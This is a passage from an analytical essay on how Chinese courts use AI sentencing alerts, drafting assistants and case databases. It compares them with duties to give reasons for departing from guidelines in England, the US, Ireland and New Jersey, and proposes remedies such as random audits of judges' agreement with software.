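The 2022 Opinions alone do not support the argument. They satisfy the first premise, because Article 5 leaves every decision to a human, but they do not create the one-sided duty in the second, because a judge can decline AI assistance without giving a reason.

Under the search rules, judges compare their view with other judges' decisions, although software may choose and rank those decisions. Some duties apply whether or not judges agree with what they consult. For example, if a party cites a guiding case, the court must state whether it referred to the case and why. Others apply only when judges disagree, such as the 2018 rule that a panel must give reasons if it rejects the majority view of the professional judges' meeting.

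Practice is less balanced than the rules. Judges should cite any guiding case they follow, but Sun Haibo's study of how judges use these cases, *指导性案例的隐性适用及其矫正*, finds that they very often follow one without mentioning it. This spares them from explaining why the case applies. Judges can also ignore a guiding case without comment, so silence doesn't always favour following the case.

All three premises hold for the alerts in Luo's account. The judge must justify a draft to court leaders if it differs from the expected result, while a draft that matches goes through. None of this applies to Shanghai's wording check, which lets the judge ignore a warning without giving a reason. The argument therefore depends more on what the judge must do after an alert than on whether a court has alerts.

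Shenzhen's drafting assistant doesn't fit the argument well, because the judge chooses the outcome, the software writes reasons for it, and the judge can change those reasons without explanation. The problem is instead that written reasons are weaker evidence that a judge has thought about the case when software can write them for any outcome.

The combined effect could be stronger. Suppose the judge in the shop theft case works in a court with both a drafting assistant and alerts that require a justification. The software drafts the judgment whether the sentence is eight months or 12. At eight months, the judge must also send the division head a written justification for departing from the recommendation, and that is the only text the judge still has to write.

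Suppose a judgment used to take an hour to write and the justification takes 30 minutes. The eight-month sentence then took 90 minutes of writing instead of 60. With software that drafts a judgment in five minutes, it takes 35 minutes instead of five. The justification still adds half an hour, but a judge has more trouble finding that time once the court has raised caseloads to match the faster drafting.

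This combination is hypothetical, but the national one-network platform would make it easier to put both tools in the same court.

### Other countries also demand reasons for departures

The argument is too broad if it applies to every duty to explain a departure, because such duties are common. Section 92 of Ireland's *Judicial Council Act 2019* requires courts to have regard to sentencing guidelines unless this would be contrary to the interests of justice. A court that sets the guidelines aside must state why, but the section doesn't require reasons from a court that takes them into account.

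England and Wales have similar one-sided duties. Under the *Sentencing Act 2020*, a court that could order an offender to pay compensation must give reasons if it doesn't. Parliament evidently wanted courts to consider compensation every time, and having to give reasons makes them less likely to forget. This duty doesn't reverse the roles of Parliament and the judge.

The Act requires every court to follow sentencing guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. If a guideline exists for the offence, this duty includes choosing a sentence within the guideline's range. This is much stricter than China's position that AI output is only a reference. But English judges must give reasons for every sentence, in open court and in ordinary language. They must identify the relevant guidelines and explain how they followed them or why they did not.

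Federal judges in the United States work with a sentencing range, in months, that depends mainly on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record. The Supreme Court made this range advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005), but Clausen explains that judges must still give written reasons for leaving it. Their position is similar to the one that worries critics of the Chinese system, because they can reject the benchmark but must write more when they do.

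*Imposition of a sentence* (18 U.S.C. § 3553(c)) requires U.S. federal courts to state their reasons for every sentence in open court. If the sentence is within the sentencing guideline range, and that range spans more than 24 months, the court must also explain why it chose that point in the range. If the sentence is outside the range, the court must give its specific reasons both aloud and on a written form.

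The form makes it quicker to agree with the guidelines than to depart from them. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Completing the SOR Form* (2025), a judge who stays within the range ticks a box and, for most ranges, need not add reasons there. A judge who leaves the range must complete a separate section. The Supreme Court held in *Rita v. United States* (2007) that a judge who simply applies the guidelines may not need to explain much. In an appeal reproduced by FindLaw, a judge had sentenced above the range but left the relevant section of the form blank, and the appeal court found that the judge had not met the duty to explain.

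Federal judges often sentence outside the range anyway. In the 2017 fiscal year, 49.1% of sentences fell within it, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. About 28% were below it at the government's request or with its support, for example because the offender had helped investigators. Judges went below it without that support in about 20% of cases and above it in 3%. The duty didn't stop judges from departing, though these figures can't show how many more would have done so without it.

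New Jersey has the rule closest to the duty that Chen reported in China. Its bail judges receive a recommendation from a risk assessment, which scores defendants on nine factors. The New Jersey Legislature's *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2021) requires a judge whose release order goes against the recommendation to explain why in that order.

The state's courts have limited the recommendation's effect. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (2017) rejected the argument that a recommendation to detain creates a presumption the defendant must overcome. In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the related case of Hassan Travis, who had the lowest possible risk scores, 1 out of 6 for both failing to appear and committing a new crime. The assessment still recommended against release because he was charged with robbery. The Supreme Court ruled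 that a recommendation based only on the charge cannot justify detention by itself, unless the charge is murder or carries a life sentence. It also allowed people detained on that ground alone to ask for a new hearing.

New Jersey's statute requires judges to explain why they reject a recommendation, but the state's courts don't let judges who agree with certain recommendations rely on them alone.

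### Four tests

These examples suggest four tests for telling an ordinary duty to explain from a reversal of human review:

- **Must the judge also give reasons for agreeing?** If so, agreement is no longer an escape from writing.
- **Does the judge decide before seeing the output?** A view formed first is a more independent check on the software.
- **Who reads the explanation?** A division head can affect the judge's career, while a party can use the explanation to appeal.
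- **Can the parties contest the recommendation?** They have the strongest reason to look for its mistakes.

| Arrangement | Reasons for agreeing? | Decides first? | Who reads the explanation? | Can parties contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Opinions | None required either way | Not required | No explanation required | No duty to tell them |
| Chinese search rules, guiding case cited by a party | Yes | Not required | Parties and others who read the judgment | Yes |
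| China's 2018 rule on rejected advice | No | Usually, since the panel proposes a result | Division head and president | No right to see it |
| Alerts in Luo's account | No | Yes, at least in draft | Court leaders | No known right |
| Shenzhen drafting assistant | Software drafts the judgment's reasons | Yes, but after seeing its summary | Parties read the judgment | They can appeal the judgment |
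| US federal guidelines | Yes, often in less detail | No | Parties, public and Sentencing Commission | Yes |
| Guidelines in England and Wales | Yes | Not required | Offender and public | Yes |
| New Jersey bail | In part | No | Parties | Yes |

The American guidelines do badly on the second test. After *Booker*, most federal appeal courts told judges to calculate the range first and then consider whether to sentence outside it, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. A judge who has just calculated a range of 10 to 16 months may find it hard to think about the offence without those numbers. A deviation alert does better because it appears after the judge has drafted a sentence. But this advantage shrinks if the court's software has already shown the judge similar cases, or if the judge learns to predict what will trigger an alert.

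The alerts in Luo's account differ more from the foreign systems on the last two tests. The American judge explains a departure to the people it affects, who can challenge both the sentence and the range. The judge in Luo's account explains it to a superior, and the thief may never know that software predicted a different sentence.

### When the benchmark is a list or a prediction

In the United States and in England and Wales, a public body drafts the guidelines and can defend or change them. Similarly, the New Jersey Legislature's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022) make the Administrative Director of the Courts responsible for the programme that produces the state's risk assessments.

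The Case Database is somewhat similar. According to Finder, an SPC division discusses each proposed case, an SPC leader approves it and the Research Office checks it. The SPC can also update or delete cases. In contrast, nobody decided that a predicted sentence of 12 months was right for this theft, although engineers wrote the program and judges chose the sentences in earlier cases.

People outside the courts can also read a guideline and criticise it. *Two Tier Justice*, by the British think tank Policy Exchange, criticised a new English guideline on community and prison sentences and recommended changes in policy. Fairly or not, it could do so because the guideline was public. A ranked list of cases on a judge's screen gives outsiders much less to examine, even if every case on it is public. To assess the ranking, they would need to know why, for example, a case that supports the judge's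 view appeared on the fourth page.

Guidelines also list their factors in advance. If an American judge gets the range wrong, the parties can point to the factor the judge miscounted. The judge must also rule on anything they dispute in the report that sets out the calculation. Article 6 of the 2022 Opinions requires that oversight bodies be able to test the software's reasoning, but it doesn't give the thief a right to know the reasons for a prediction.

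On appeal, an American court first checks the procedure. *Where Procedure Meets Substance*, a Defender Services Office guide for defence lawyers, explains that a judge commits a procedural error by failing to adequately explain the sentence, including any deviation from the range. The court then reviews whether the sentence is reasonable, even if it falls within the range. In *Mercedes*, the New Jersey Supreme Court also examined what counts as a "pending charge", one of the nine factors in the risk score. Chinese defendants can appeal their sentences too, but they can hardly challenge a factor in an alert they don't know about.

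The systems also differ in who receives a judge's reasons, and this difference matters more over time. American courts must send their reasons for each sentence to the Sentencing Commission. If hundreds of judges reject a range for the same reason, the Commission can learn that the range may be wrong. Reasons that go only to a division head don't reach anyone who can correct the software.

Without that feedback, a prediction can become self-confirming. In the shop theft example, the five earlier sentences average 12 months. If the judge keeps the eight-month sentence and the court adds it to the data, the average for the next case falls to 11.3 months. If the judge gives in and imposes 12 months, the average stays at 12 and is now based on six cases, even though the judge in the sixth thought eight months was right.

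These differences answer much of the objection from foreign law. They count most against predictions and less against the Case Database, whose cases are public and whose approval process involves identifiable people.

### Reasons in every judgment

A defender of the Chinese system could reply that judges have to give reasons for their decisions whether or not they follow the AI's recommendation. The Civil Procedure Law, for example, requires a judgment to state the result and the reasons for it. On this view, having to explain departures to court leaders is only an extra check on unusual cases.

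This weakens the second premise, especially in civil cases. In the shelving dispute, the shop can read why the panel awarded 65,000 yuan and challenge the reasoning on appeal, even if it doesn't know which earlier cases influenced the panel.

But a judgment can give reasons for its result without showing why the judge accepted the benchmark. A panel that awards 65,000 yuan can cite the law on excessive penalties and apply the usual formula. It need not explain why a supplier who delayed on purpose should pay the same as one whose truck broke down. If the panel awards 120,000 yuan, it must address that difference at length, because the deliberate delay is its reason for departing from the benchmark.

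Yang Zhiwen (2022) sets a higher standard in *类案适用的司法论证*, an article on how judges should justify their use of similar cases. He argues that judges must prove that cases are similar, even when the similarity looks obvious. They should compare the facts in dispute, then the facts established by evidence, and finally the legal meaning of those facts. Even when the cases match closely, the judge must also state a general rule that covers both, show why that rule is justified and, if someone points to a difference, explain why it doesn't matter.

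Yang illustrates this with an American case about a passenger whose money was stolen from a steamboat cabin. One precedent made innkeepers strictly liable for guests' stolen valuables, while another protected railways from liability for thefts in sleeping cars. The court followed the inn case because a cabin passenger relies on the company for a secure room much as a hotel guest does. It also explained why an open railway berth was different, so a reader could check its reasoning on both the precedent it followed and the one it rejected.

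If Chinese judges met Yang's standard, the reply would largely succeed. But Sun found that judges often follow guiding cases without mentioning them, which suggests that many judges do not meet it.

### The superior behind the screen

The other reply is that people are still doing the reviewing. Court leaders supervised judges long before the software existed, and an alert just helps them find judgments to read. Gu and Clarke both link the use of earlier cases to control within the courts. Finder notes that an earlier reform plan tried to make courts less like administrative agencies, and that the Case Database is evidence of a change in direction. If this reply is right, the rules continue an old practice of human supervision instead of reversing human review of AI.

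This is largely correct about who has the power. Software can't block a promotion or send a case to the adjudication committee. A division head can also be a second human check on the software. If the head reads the theft file after an alert, notices that the software missed the thief's surrender and approves an eight-month sentence, two people have reviewed the software's recommendation and rejected it.

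The software alerts the head only to cases where a judge departed from its proposal. In the court with 1,000 theft cases, the alerts lead the head to the 60 departures, even if all of them are right, but not to the 60 wrong proposals that judges accepted. A conscientious head can side with the judge in a disagreement, but can't find mistakes through alerts when the judge accepted the proposal. Having a human reviewer therefore answers the objection that machines supervise judges, but not the objection that the court checks only departures.

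### How courts could restore the balance, and at what cost

A rule could require judges to give reasons for agreeing with the software. A judge would explain why its answer fits the case, or name the reasons that support the same result without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court set a similar requirement in *State v. Loomis* (2016, available from FindLaw), where the judge had received a risk score from COMPAS, a program Northpointe designed to help prison authorities place and manage offenders. The court let judges consider such scores but told them to explain which other factors independently supported the sentence.

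The obvious drawback is the time explanations take. If each takes 15 minutes, a Shenzhen judge with 744 cases a year would spend 186 hours writing one for every case, about 9% of a 2,000-hour working year. Limiting the duty to the most serious or disputed tenth of cases would cut that to about 19 hours. Having a drafting assistant write the explanations would save time but defeat their purpose. I expect standard phrases would spread quickly among busy judges, as they do on most compulsory forms.

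Judges could record a provisional view before seeing the software's output. For example, a judge would enter eight months, see the prediction of 12 months, and then choose a final sentence. Over many cases, the court could see how often judges changed their minds after seeing the prediction. It could also examine a sample of the files to assess whether those changes were for the better.

The judge would lose the software's help at the start, when it might point out a forgotten fact. Some judges would enter a careless guess to get to the prediction, while others might stick to their first figure because it is on record. Division heads could also use the record as a new way to supervise judges, by asking why one moved from eight months to 12, or refused to. Courts would need to keep provisional views out of appraisals and convince judges that they were doing so.

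Judges could address their explanations to the parties. The judgment would disclose any AI recommendation or alert that the judge considered and explain the judge's response to it. A defendant in a theft case could then argue, for example, that the program had missed his surrender. Chinese courts already do something like this when they respond to guiding cases and database cases that parties cite.

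Disclosure would make judgments longer and probably lead to more appeals, since a thief who got 12 months would appeal if he learned that the software had suggested eight. Lawyers might also learn which facts to exaggerate. Some judges could become more cautious, because the public might accuse them of favouritism for any sentence below the software's prediction. Parties also need to be able to challenge a judge's agreement with a recommendation, as well as a departure from it. Lu's proposed direct appeal to the SPC would make departures even riskier unless parties could also complain that a court had followed a case that wasn't really similar.

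Courts could **randomly audit agreement with the software**. Staff would randomly select some of the cases in which the judge accepted its answer, and an experienced judge would decide them again from the file. Of the four remedies, only this one directly targets the 60 unnoticed errors, and it adds no work to most cases.

A 5% sample of the 940 agreements contains 47 cases. On average, about three of them would be among the 60 errors. At two hours a file, the audit would take 94 hours. It wouldn't measure the error rate precisely, because the sample could easily contain one error or five. Reading all 940 files would take 1,880 hours, nearly a full year's work for one judge.

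The auditor must not see the software's answer before reviewing the case, or the audit may repeat the original mistake. The audit should also report errors to the people who maintain the software, and not just lower the judge's score. Otherwise, judges who fear being audited for agreeing with the software as much as being warned for departing from it may become more anxious about both. Courts may already have much of the time they need for these audits, since some division heads check judgments at random. If division heads began some of those checks by reading the case file without seeing the software's prediction or the judge's sentence, they could test both.
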